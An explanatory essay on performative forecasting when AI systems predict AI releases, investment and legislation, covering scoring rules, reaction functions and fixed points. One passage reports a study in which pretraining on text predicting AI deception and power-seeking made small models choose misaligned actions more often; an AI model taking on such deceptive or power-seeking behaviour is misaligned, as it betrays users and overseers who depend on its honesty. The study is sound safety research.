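# Performative and self-fulfilling predictions when AI systems forecast AI progress and policy

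## How forecasts are scored, and the assumption that they change nothing

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that names the fastest road home after a concert, which leads enough drivers to take that road that it clogs. A published probability that a company will release a new AI model by June, or that a committee will pass a bill, can also affect the outcome, because investors, employees, lobbyists and legislators can all read it and act on it.

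The idea that predictions can change what they predict is much older than AI. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, name John Venn as perhaps the first influential scholar to comment on it, having noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning by studying predictive models whose deployment shifts the data they are meant to predict. Since then, AI systems have become able to assign probabilities to almost any question about public affairs, including questions about AI.

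### What AI forecasters do, and how good they are

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process with prompts and tools (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs dozens of its own bots with simple scaffolds in its tournaments. Each bot searches the internet for news on the question and puts a summary into a prompt of about thirty lines. The model must state the time left until the answer is known, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a probability. The prompt also includes advice to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time. The bot does this five times and submits an aggregate. Stronger entries run several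 research processes in parallel before they forecast.

These systems have improved quickly. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on topical questions, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A few weeks earlier de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had counted AI agents in five of the top ten places, and took back a judgement from the year before that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. (De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies.)

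In a contest with hundreds of entrants, luck can have a large effect on who finishes near the top, so a comparison between fixed teams is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large in more than nine samples out of ten. The bot team had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

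The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches much the same conclusion from a different test. "Superforecasters" are the people with the best records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The main reason for caution, which Harford also gives, is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, disputes parity altogether in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to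 superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites a large lead for the Metaculus professionals, but the 2026 seasons no longer show a large lead.

Near-parity therefore seems a fair reading of the evidence on ordinary short-term questions. Questions about AI itself are a partial exception. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, observes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that people who became known for forecasting AI by taking trend lines seriously made technical predictions that held up, but that their political and geopolitical predictions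 mostly did not. A forecaster's good record on model capabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well they will forecast legislation.

### Why quick questions about AI are attractive

Anyone choosing an adviser on AI will want to see a track record on the subject, and questions that resolve within weeks are the easiest way to get one. In its spring tournament, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file the first paperwork for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026, and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1 (it was). Questions about release dates, funding rounds and committee votes are also useful because the answer comes soon and usually goes on public record. The system can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it when the system makes its forecast. Harford argues that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification,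 and that forecasts that can turn out wrong are a way to get around this.

Scoring forecasters reliably also takes many questions. The spring comparison covered 99, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score against the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many questions. An adviser who answers one ten-year question a year will never answer that many, while Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a small bot tournament that restarts every two weeks.

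Events that resolve quickly are often decisions made by a handful of people. A company chooses its release date, and a committee chair chooses whether to hold a vote. These people can read forecasts too. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes probabilities from three AI forecasting companies publicly available online, along with the reasoning behind them.

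### Marking a probability

Write p for the reported probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is the squared difference, (p − y)². A forecaster who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and constant answers of 0.5 cost 0.25 every time. (Harford's reference points for ForecastBench fit the formula 100 × (1 − √loss), so a score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier loss of about 0.097.)

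Suppose now that the true chance of a release by June is 0.7, that the adviser knows this, and that nothing anyone reports will alter it. The honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A bolder report of 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does a timid 0.5. The pattern is general. If q is the true probability, the expected Brier loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

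The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty and does not depend on p. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one.

Rules with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. Many sensible-looking rules lack it, such as scoring by the unsquared distance between p and y. With q = 0.7, the honest report then has an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so the adviser can expect a better score by claiming certainty.

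The other common proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. In the same example, an honest report averages −0.61 and a report of 0.9 averages −0.76. The log score penalizes confident errors much more harshly than the Brier loss does, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the log score is the negative of the loss developers use to train large language models on text.

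Metaculus scores its team contests with a variant of the log score, which is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. On yes/no questions, the 0.26-point gap quoted above means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about a quarter of 1% lower than the professionals did. The 20-point gap of mid-2025 means that their probability was typically about 18% lower.

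### The assumption, and what replaces it

The argument for honesty compares different reports while holding q still. It needs the report to have no effect on the event, and most writing on scoring rules takes this for granted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found it written out in a paper by McCarthy from 1956, as an explicit assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it.)

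In a tournament, the assumption that forecasts change nothing is often close to true. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts private throughout the spring contest and also hid the bots' forecasts, mainly to stop copying, so no company could have moved a filing date in response to them. An adviser gives forecasts to clients who can act on them, including investors and legislative staff, so a tournament record does not necessarily carry over to advising.

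We can drop the assumption by letting the probability of the event depend on the announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues write f(p) for the expert's belief about the event given that it has announced p. If the expert understands its own influence correctly, f(p) is also the event's actual probability once people have responded, which makes f the reaction function. f(∅) is the probability if nobody announces a forecast.

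Suppose a bill on AI audits has a 40% chance of passing committee if the adviser makes no forecast, so f(∅) = 0.4. The adviser announces 80%.

- If wavering members decide to join the likely winners and the chance rises to 60%, the forecast is *self-fulfilling*: its announcement moved the outcome towards the announced figure.
- If the bill's opponents take fright, start lobbying and push the chance down to 20%, the forecast is *self-defeating*: its announcement moved the outcome away from the figure.

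A *fixed point* of a reaction function f is a forecast p with f(p) = p. For example, an adviser announces a 60% chance that a lab will release its model by June, and after customers and rivals respond, the chance is 60%. A reaction function may have one fixed point, several or none.

Definitions of "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" vary. Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" as another name for a fixed point, while Boeken and colleagues call any forecast that fails to match its own consequences self-defeating. The directional meanings are more convenient for probabilities, because influence is so often partial. The 80% forecast that raised the bill's chances from 40% to 60% moved the probability towards its own value but was still 20 points too high. A fixed point also need not involve any influence. If nobody listens to the adviser, the honest forecast is trivially a fixed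 point.

A straight line is the simplest reaction function that can represent all of this:

f(p) = b + α(p − b).

Here b is a baseline probability and α is the strength of influence. Announcing p moves the probability away from b by α times the difference p − b. With b = 0.4 and α = 0.5, announcing 0.8 gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, as in the first version of the audit bill. With α = −0.5 it gives 0.2, as in the second version. McCarthy's assumption is the case α = 0. At α = 1 the resulting probability always equals the announced one, so every announcement is correct. For any other value of α, the only fixed point, where the two are equal, is b. For the formula to give a probability between 0 and 1 for every possible announcement, α cannot exceed 1 or fall below a limit that depends on b (−2/3 when b = 0.4).

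The model is crude in two ways. First, real reactions have thresholds. A chair who schedules a vote only when passage looks more likely than not will ignore a move from 20% to 30% but respond to one from 45% to 55%, and no single α describes both reactions. Second, equating b with f(∅) is an extra assumption, though usually a harmless one. Announcing 40% on a bill that nobody had been thinking about may put it on the agenda, in which case publishing a baseline forecast has a different effect from publishing nothing.

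When the probability of the event, q, depends on the reported forecast, p, we replace q with f(p), and the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier loss becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)). This term now depends on the report, so an honest forecast may no longer minimize the expected loss.

### Three things that look similar

A forecaster with inside information can build a remarkable record without influencing anything. Suppose an employee who has seen the launch calendar gives a 95% chance that a model will be released on a certain day, and it is. The release would have been just as likely had the employee said 5%, or nothing, so α is zero. Forecast and outcome move together in the data, which can be mistaken for influence. But f(p) is the probability that would result from announcing p with everything else left as it was, not the frequency of events on the occasions when someone announced p. This is why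 Boeken and colleagues write it in the notation of causal models, as the distribution of the outcome when one *sets* the forecast. A forecast can also be both informed and performative, as when the employee's forecast becomes public and the lab changes its date in response.

A bettor may also bring about the outcome by means other than the forecast. For example, a lobbyist might bet that a bill will fail and then pay for the campaign that defeats it. This also violates McCarthy's assumption, since the forecaster influences the event through the campaign. But the bet is not a performative forecast, because keeping it secret would not have changed the outcome.

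Finally, a forecast may be right without having affected the outcome. An adviser who gives a 2% chance that a bill with no sponsor will become law this month will nearly always score well, even though nobody acts differently because of the forecast. King and Mertens exclude such cases by defining a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that brings about its own truth. Distinguishing a self-fulfilling forecast from one that is merely correct requires comparing f(p) with f(∅), but for any one question we can observe the outcome under only one of those conditions.

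## How forecasts about AI can change investment, releases and votes

Nobody can observe the same question both with and without a forecast, but researchers can still estimate a forecast's effect imperfectly. The most reliable method is to show different forecasts to different people at random, as in a drug trial. A later section discusses applying this method by publishing real forecasts at random. Another method is to look for forecasts that were wrong by accident, for example because of a programming error. The error contains no news about the event, so people who respond to it are responding to the forecast itself. The weakest common method is to watch prices for a day or two after publication and assume that nothing else important happened.

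All the measured effects below come from forecasts by people, from statistical models of polls and votes, or from events that only resemble forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a forecast by an AI system has changed an investment, a release date or a vote.

### Investment

Forecasts affect AI progress most directly through investment. Training a model takes chips and data centers, which companies buy largely with investors' money, and investors decide how much to put in based on what they expect AI to earn. If a forecast of fast progress raises those expectations, investors put in more money and progress may speed up. A share price can react within minutes and a funding round within weeks, but a large data center usually takes a year or more to build. This month's forecasts can therefore affect an AI company's valuation in June much more than they can affect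 what models will be able to do in June.

The best-known market reaction to a piece of writing about AI's future followed "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay posted by the small investment research firm Citrini Research on Sunday, February 22, 2026. The essay looks back from an imagined 2028 in which AI agents have taken over much white-collar work and consumer spending has collapsed. Share prices fell sharply the next day. That afternoon, the market commentator DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the week's dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". By Thursday the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel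 Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarized as a charge that the essay's believers did not understand macroeconomics. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of listeners despite including reminders that it was a drama.

It is hard to say how much of the fall the essay caused. The timing suggests that it contributed, since the essay appeared while the market was closed and the selling came on the next trading day. But DePorre also describes a market that was already nervous after earlier AI-related losses, and commentators name a cause whenever the market falls, even if there is no single one. Investors may also have been reacting to a warning to white-collar workers that the AI executive Matt Shumer had posted earlier that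 month, which was viewed 85 million times, according to Fortune (2026).

The closest thing to a measurement of the essay's effect is an exploratory study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) of how share prices moved when companies disclosed new abilities of AI agents. Vendors of older kinds of services had a return of about −6.39% over three days around February 24. That window also contains the Monday of the Citrini sell-off, so the figure mixes reactions to the essay with reactions to real products. It is at best a loose upper limit on the essay's effect for one group of companies. The essay probably contributed to the fall, but nobody has established by how much.

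The Citrini essay gave no probability and said it was not a prediction. If it moved prices anyway, it did so through a vivid story, which the reaction function f(p) leaves out because it depends only on the announced number. An AI system that gives a 10% chance of a crash along with two gripping pages on how it would unfold may therefore have more influence than one that gives 30% and a table. It is also unclear whether the essay's influence makes its scenario more or less likely. Falling share prices make the financial part more likely, so the essay could be self-fulfilling about markets. But they also make it harder to raise money for data centers, which could make the essay self-defeating about technology by delaying the AI agents whose success sets off the crisis in the story.

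The share-price reaction to actual releases is a useful yardstick for ordinary forecasts, such as the date of the next model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each release, it ranks US companies by "AI beta", a measure of how closely a company's share price had moved with AI use over the previous 13 weeks. From the day before a release to the day after, the companies with the highest AI betas outperformed those with the lowest by 1.09% on average, after adjusting for the market as a whole. The gap was 0.29% for releases by other developers.

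A forecast of a model's release should usually affect company values less than the release itself. Suppose investors already gave a model a 60% chance of being released, and its release raised the value of the exposed companies by the full 1.09%. That rise reflects a 40-point increase in probability, so a forecast that raised investors' probability from 60% to 70% would have a quarter of the effect, or about 0.27%. Even this estimate is generous, because a release also reveals how good the model is, which a forecast of its date does not. A change of 0.27% is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements. Forecasts about AI's whole future can have larger effects because they concern far more than one product.

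The best evidence that a forecast alone can move prices comes from the night of the 2018 US midterms. FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial vote counts and, at about 8:15 p.m., put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, show that the odds of a Republican victory on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Little else was happening at that hour, and financial experts attributed the rise in yields to the inflation that investors expected under a Republican House. Because the forecast was wrong for technical reasons, it and the markets were probably not both responding to a real change in the election. However, traders were watching the same early counts and could have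 made the same mistake without the forecast.

On longer timescales, the usual example of a forecast that an industry made true is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the pace to every two years. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, mostly from separate companies, and a supplier that is ready long before the others has spent its money too early. A shared date helps with this. From the 1990s the industry published formal roadmaps of what had to be ready and when, and a chipmaker that planned for a slower pace could expect to lose customers to those that kept up. Each firm thus had a reason to meet the forecast as long as it expected the others to. (Other paces might have sustained themselves in the same way, a possibility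 that belongs to the next section.)

It is hard to tell how much of the progress the forecast produced, because nobody can observe the chip industry without Moore's law. Customers would have paid for faster chips in any case. Unlike most forecasts, a roadmap is also a joint plan backed by research money. AI companies, chipmakers and electricity suppliers now face a similar timing problem, so a widely accepted curve for AI progress could come to play the same role, though this is conjecture.

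Sometimes the forecaster invests too. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI as capable as a human expert was plausible by 2027. He also started an investment fund of the same name. Gryc (2026) argues in a company blog post, *Situational Awareness and the Impending Market Volatility*, that the fund's rise over about 18 months and its troubles in the summer of 2026 were both part of a "reflexive" trend, in which excitement and borrowed money push prices up and later down. Gryc does not estimate how much the essays contributed, which would be hard to do because the fund's purchases could raise prices even if nobody had read the essays.

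### Release dates

Release dates seem to be the outcome that a forecast could most easily change, because a few executives can decide when a finished model comes out. If a lab plans to launch in late June and reads that a rival will probably launch in mid-June, it may launch sooner to avoid looking second-best for two weeks, or wait longer to keep the rival's publicity from drawing attention away from its own launch. The rival can then react to the lab's new date.

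Labs do seem to react to one another's actual releases. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch up to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on December 11. However, OpenAI's Fidji Simo told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red, according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI built the model for its own reasons and only hurried the last few weeks, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much earlier the model came out as a result.

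A similar sequence followed the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2026. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first on a leading index of model ability, and Google released new models too. Some commentators inferred that US labs keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor gets ahead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the sequence fits this theory but no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic could also have planned the date months earlier.

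In both cases the labs were reacting, if at all, to a model that people could use. A forecast of a rival's release is weaker evidence, and there is no documented case of a lab changing a date because of one. Labs are also limited in how far they can move a date, because they can't release a model they haven't trained and they need enough computing capacity to serve it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 within days because demand exceeded its capacity. Competitive pressure can plausibly move the launch of a nearly finished model by days or weeks.

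A small shift in a release date can change the answer to a forecasting question if the deadline is close to the planned date. Launching three days early changes whether a lab releases "by June 30" if it had planned to launch on July 2, but not if it had planned to launch in September. Questions with a deadline close to the planned date are both the hardest to forecast and the easiest to influence. Tournaments have good reason to ask them, since questions with obvious answers do not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

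People inside the labs also appear to bet on these questions. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that, in the week before GPT-5.2 came out, several accounts on the betting site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, and four of them together made over $13,000. An attentive reader could have placed the same bet, because The Verge had already pointed to a launch that week, though the suspicion of insider trading is understandable. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* offers firmer evidence. It relays a report that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, and puts the number of suspect positions at 77. Some people may have known release dates in advance, but none of this evidence shows that anyone changed a date.

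The clearest case of a person using their control over an outcome to decide a prediction market does not involve AI. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes an October 2025 earnings call held by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. People had bet about $84,000 on which words would come up in the call. At the end, chief executive Brian Armstrong decided the outcome of those bets in a few seconds by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

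This shows that a market on an event can cause that event. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular forecast, because Armstrong could have read the same list whether the market put the chance of each word at 10% or at 90%. The outcome changed because someone had asked the question. In the notation of the previous section, f(p) may have been close to 1 for every p while f(∅) was much lower, which the straight-line model with b = f(∅) cannot represent. Saying five extra words also took almost no effort. Moving the launch of a flagship model by a week can disrupt testing, marketing and sales, so it is an expensive way to win $13,000, although an employee who collects the winnings does not bear those costs.

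### Votes and rules

A forecast that a bill will pass could mobilize its opponents, make its supporters complacent, attract legislators who want to be on the winning side, or lead lobbyists to spend their money on a bill with a closer vote. Experiments have tested only some of these effects, mostly whether election forecasts discourage people from voting.

Westwood and colleagues also ran the main experiment, in which 1,171 people recruited online played five rounds of a voting game. A computer put each player on one of two teams and gave them $15. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share for their team and a probability that it would win, both chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the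 probability was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. Because the forecasts were random, they must have caused the drop.

The estimates suggest that probabilities reduce voting more than projected vote shares do mainly because probabilities are usually much further from 50%. Each point away from 50% reduced voting by an estimated 0.17 percentage points for probabilities and 0.13 for vote shares. The vote-share estimate is imprecise because the shares only ranged from 40% to 60%, and the researchers did not detect an effect. In a companion survey of 4,151 people, a projected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. By the game's estimates, the 55% figure would reduce voting by about 0.7 points and the 87% figure by about 6.3, even though both summarize the same polls.

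The survey also helps explain why. People who saw the 87% figure expected the candidate to receive 64.6% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 55% figure expected 56.5%. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability gave roughly that number as the candidate's vote share. AI forecasters nearly always answer in probabilities, so readers could misread their forecasts in the same way, though professional readers are presumably less likely to do so.

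A game with a $1 stake differs from a real election, where people vote out of habit and duty. Evidence from real elections is mixed. In a study that Westwood and colleagues cite, turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. Telling people by telephone that a race was close also raised turnout among those who picked up. But trials that sent the message by postcard found no effect. The studies that Westwood and colleagues cite for this include *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), a field study of beliefs about closeness in elections for state governor. Many recipients may never have read the postcards. Closeness may also matter little once people have other reasons to vote.

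A forecast that lowers turnout changes who wins only if it reaches or affects the two sides unequally. Suppose 52% of the electorate supports one side, 48% supports the other, and 60% of each would normally vote. If a lopsided forecast cuts turnout to 54% on both sides, the result is still 52 to 48. If it cuts turnout to 54% only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets 49.4% of the vote and loses. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They argue, however, that unequal reach may have changed the result in 2016, when the websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences and Hillary Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment can't show that it happened.

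Nearly all the members of a legislative committee turn up, their votes are public, and they know far more about a bill's prospects than voters know about an election. A forecast is more likely to matter there through the people who put pressure on members. Research on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which the US Congress considered in 2009 and 2010, gives some sense of scale. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, and a prediction market ran on its chances. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes how the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared that market with the stock market. They counted a company as an expected winner if its shares rose when passage became more likely, and as an expected loser if its shares fell. They then combined these estimates with records of what each company spent on lobbying.

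The expected losers from the Waxman–Markey bill lobbied more effectively than the expected winners, who spent more. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. According to McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, the study leaves out private companies and advocacy groups, though publicly traded companies accounted for about 86% of the spending. McMahon adds that the study could not rule out effects of the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party or the death of Senator Edward Kennedy.

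Meng and Rode used the prediction market to measure how lobbying changed the bill's chances. They did not test whether the market's prices led anyone to lobby harder. Their estimate is still useful for judging whether the previous section's example is plausible. In that example, a forecast of 80% frightened opponents of an AI audit bill so much that its chance fell from 40% to 20%. That drop is larger than the 13-point net effect of all corporate lobbying on Waxman–Markey. It is still possible, because lobbying by the two sides of Waxman–Markey partly cancelled out, and a forecast might stir only one side. But a forecast that raised lobbying spending by a few percent would probably change the odds by much less than 13 points, particularly since emLab also reports diminishing returns to lobbying. If opponents are generally the more effective lobbyists, forecasts of passage will also tend to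 be self-defeating when both sides respond equally.

The most prominent case in AI policy is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI could become superhuman within a few years. The leading lab races ahead in one ending and slows down in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They stress that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim for accuracy. They add in a footnote that they hope the events do not happen, so they would presumably be glad if the scenario proved self-defeating.

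Officials noticed the AI 2027 scenario. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, points out that Vice President JD Vance mentioned it and that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, reacted with annoyance when one of its authors later gave longer timelines. The authors reply that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later from the start. Marcus, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, also argues that US policy has grown up around a fantasy and that scenarios like this one work as marketing for AI companies that want to raise money.

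There is little evidence for these larger claims. An official who mentions the scenario may have acted no differently because of it. US politicians were talking about an AI race with China well before the scenario came out in April 2025, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted human-level AI within about five years. It also isn't clear which policy the scenario would encourage, since a reader could conclude that the US should slow down because AI may escape human control, or that it should speed up because China is close behind. To establish influence, we would need something like a draft order or a committee memo that changed after its author read the scenario, and no such document seems to be public. There also seems to be no public account of an official changing a vote or a rule because of an AI system's forecast.

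### Forecasts that become training data

Forecasts of how AI systems will behave can influence those systems even if no person reads them. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including predictions that AI will deceive people or seek power, and a model may learn from these how an AI is expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI behavior. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment shows that a large amount of such text can change how a small model behaves, but a single published forecast is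 a tiny fraction of a training set. A forecast can also only affect models that developers train after it is published, so it cannot influence questions that resolve within weeks in this way.

### Why most forecasts move nothing, and what many readers change

These cases may be exceptions among forecasts about AI. People remember the Citrini essay because the market fell the next day, and nobody keeps a list of the alarming essays that weren't followed by a fall. A forecast changes an outcome only if it reaches somebody who can affect that outcome, gives that person new information, and changes what they do, and if other people's reactions don't cancel the change. Most forecasts never reach such a person. Many of the rest contain nothing new, because investors and legislators have usually heard the same news as the forecaster.

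The skeptic seems right about most single forecasts today. A typical question about a committee vote has a few hundred readers, most of whom have no say in the vote, so setting α to zero is a good approximation. The measured effects are also modest. Turnout changed by a few percentage points in a game designed to detect such effects, and bonds moved by a few basis points for part of an evening.

That argument is about one forecast with few readers, but an AI system can give the same forecast to millions. The simplest consequence is that small reactions add up. Suppose one reader's response, perhaps a phone call or a small donation, gives the forecast an influence of α = 0.0005 on the audit bill. Announcing 80% when the baseline is 40% then raises the bill's chance by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody could detect. If 1,000 readers respond the same way and their effects add up, α is 0.5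 and the chance rises by 20 percentage points.

Errors also stop cancelling. Imagine 1,000 investors who each consult a different adviser, with a typical error of 10 percentage points per adviser. If the errors are independent, some investors are too hopeful and others too gloomy, and the typical error of their average belief is 10/√1000, or about 0.3 points. If all of them consult the same adviser, it is the full 10 points. In general, for n advisers whose errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard deviation of the average error is

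σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.5, even 1,000 different advisers only bring it down to about 7 points. Using several AI models therefore protects less than it seems to if developers trained them on much the same text. Gong makes the related argument that the risk AI agents pose to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how tightly their outputs are tied to trades, and how far institutions rely on the same providers. Gong's model is stylized, and Gong does not claim to have validated it.

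Readers may also act on a forecast they don't believe if they know that others are reading it. Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was a sound bank that fails because of a rumor. A depositor who knows the rumor is false still has a reason to withdraw money before everyone else does. An investor who thinks an AI system is too pessimistic about a chip company might sell for the same reason, but only if the investor can guess what forecast other people are getting from it. If one system advises most investors, the investor can do this by asking it a single question.

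Several things weaken these effects. People who ask the same model about the same bill will word their questions differently and may get different probabilities. Readers may include both supporters and opponents, whose reactions may offset each other. People also ignore much of the advice they receive. Still, human forecasting shows how concentrated attention can become. Westwood and colleagues counted 281,661 tweets from roughly the last three months of the 2016 campaign that linked to the major probabilistic forecasts, about ten times as many as linked to the major collections of polls.

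An adviser's influence can therefore grow even if the adviser stays the same. If a good record in private tournaments attracts a million users, the same system answering the same kind of question may have a substantial α, and the tournaments won't have tested how it performs under those conditions.

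## When a public forecast can be correct, and what to announce when several would be

An adviser whose forecasts change events must account for that effect, and some scholars doubted that anyone could. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts, unlike forecasts of natural events, influence what they are about, and that this necessarily invalidates them. The philosopher Karl Popper later named this influence the "Oedipus effect". In an example he discussed, someone predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Everybody sells on the third day to avoid the fall, so prices drop early and the prediction is wrong.

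Adjusting the forecast for the reaction doesn't obviously help, because people will then react to the adjusted forecast. Suppose that a bill on AI audits has a 90% chance of passing committee if nobody publishes a forecast, because its opponents aren't paying attention. A published forecast alerts them, and they work harder the higher it is:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

Announcing 90% cuts the bill's chance of passing to 36%. If the adviser foresees this and announces 36% instead, that reassures the bill's opponents, and the chance rises to 68.4%. Announcing 68.4% lowers it to 49.0%. The adviser could seemingly keep revising the forecast forever without getting it right.

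### Why a correct forecast usually exists

The corrections shrink, however. The sequence runs 90%, 36%, 68.4%, 49.0%, 60.6%, 53.6%, and each figure is 60% as far from the eventual answer as the one before it. That answer is 56.25%, the solution of p = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the adviser announces 56.25%, the opponents lobby just enough to make that the bill's actual chance.

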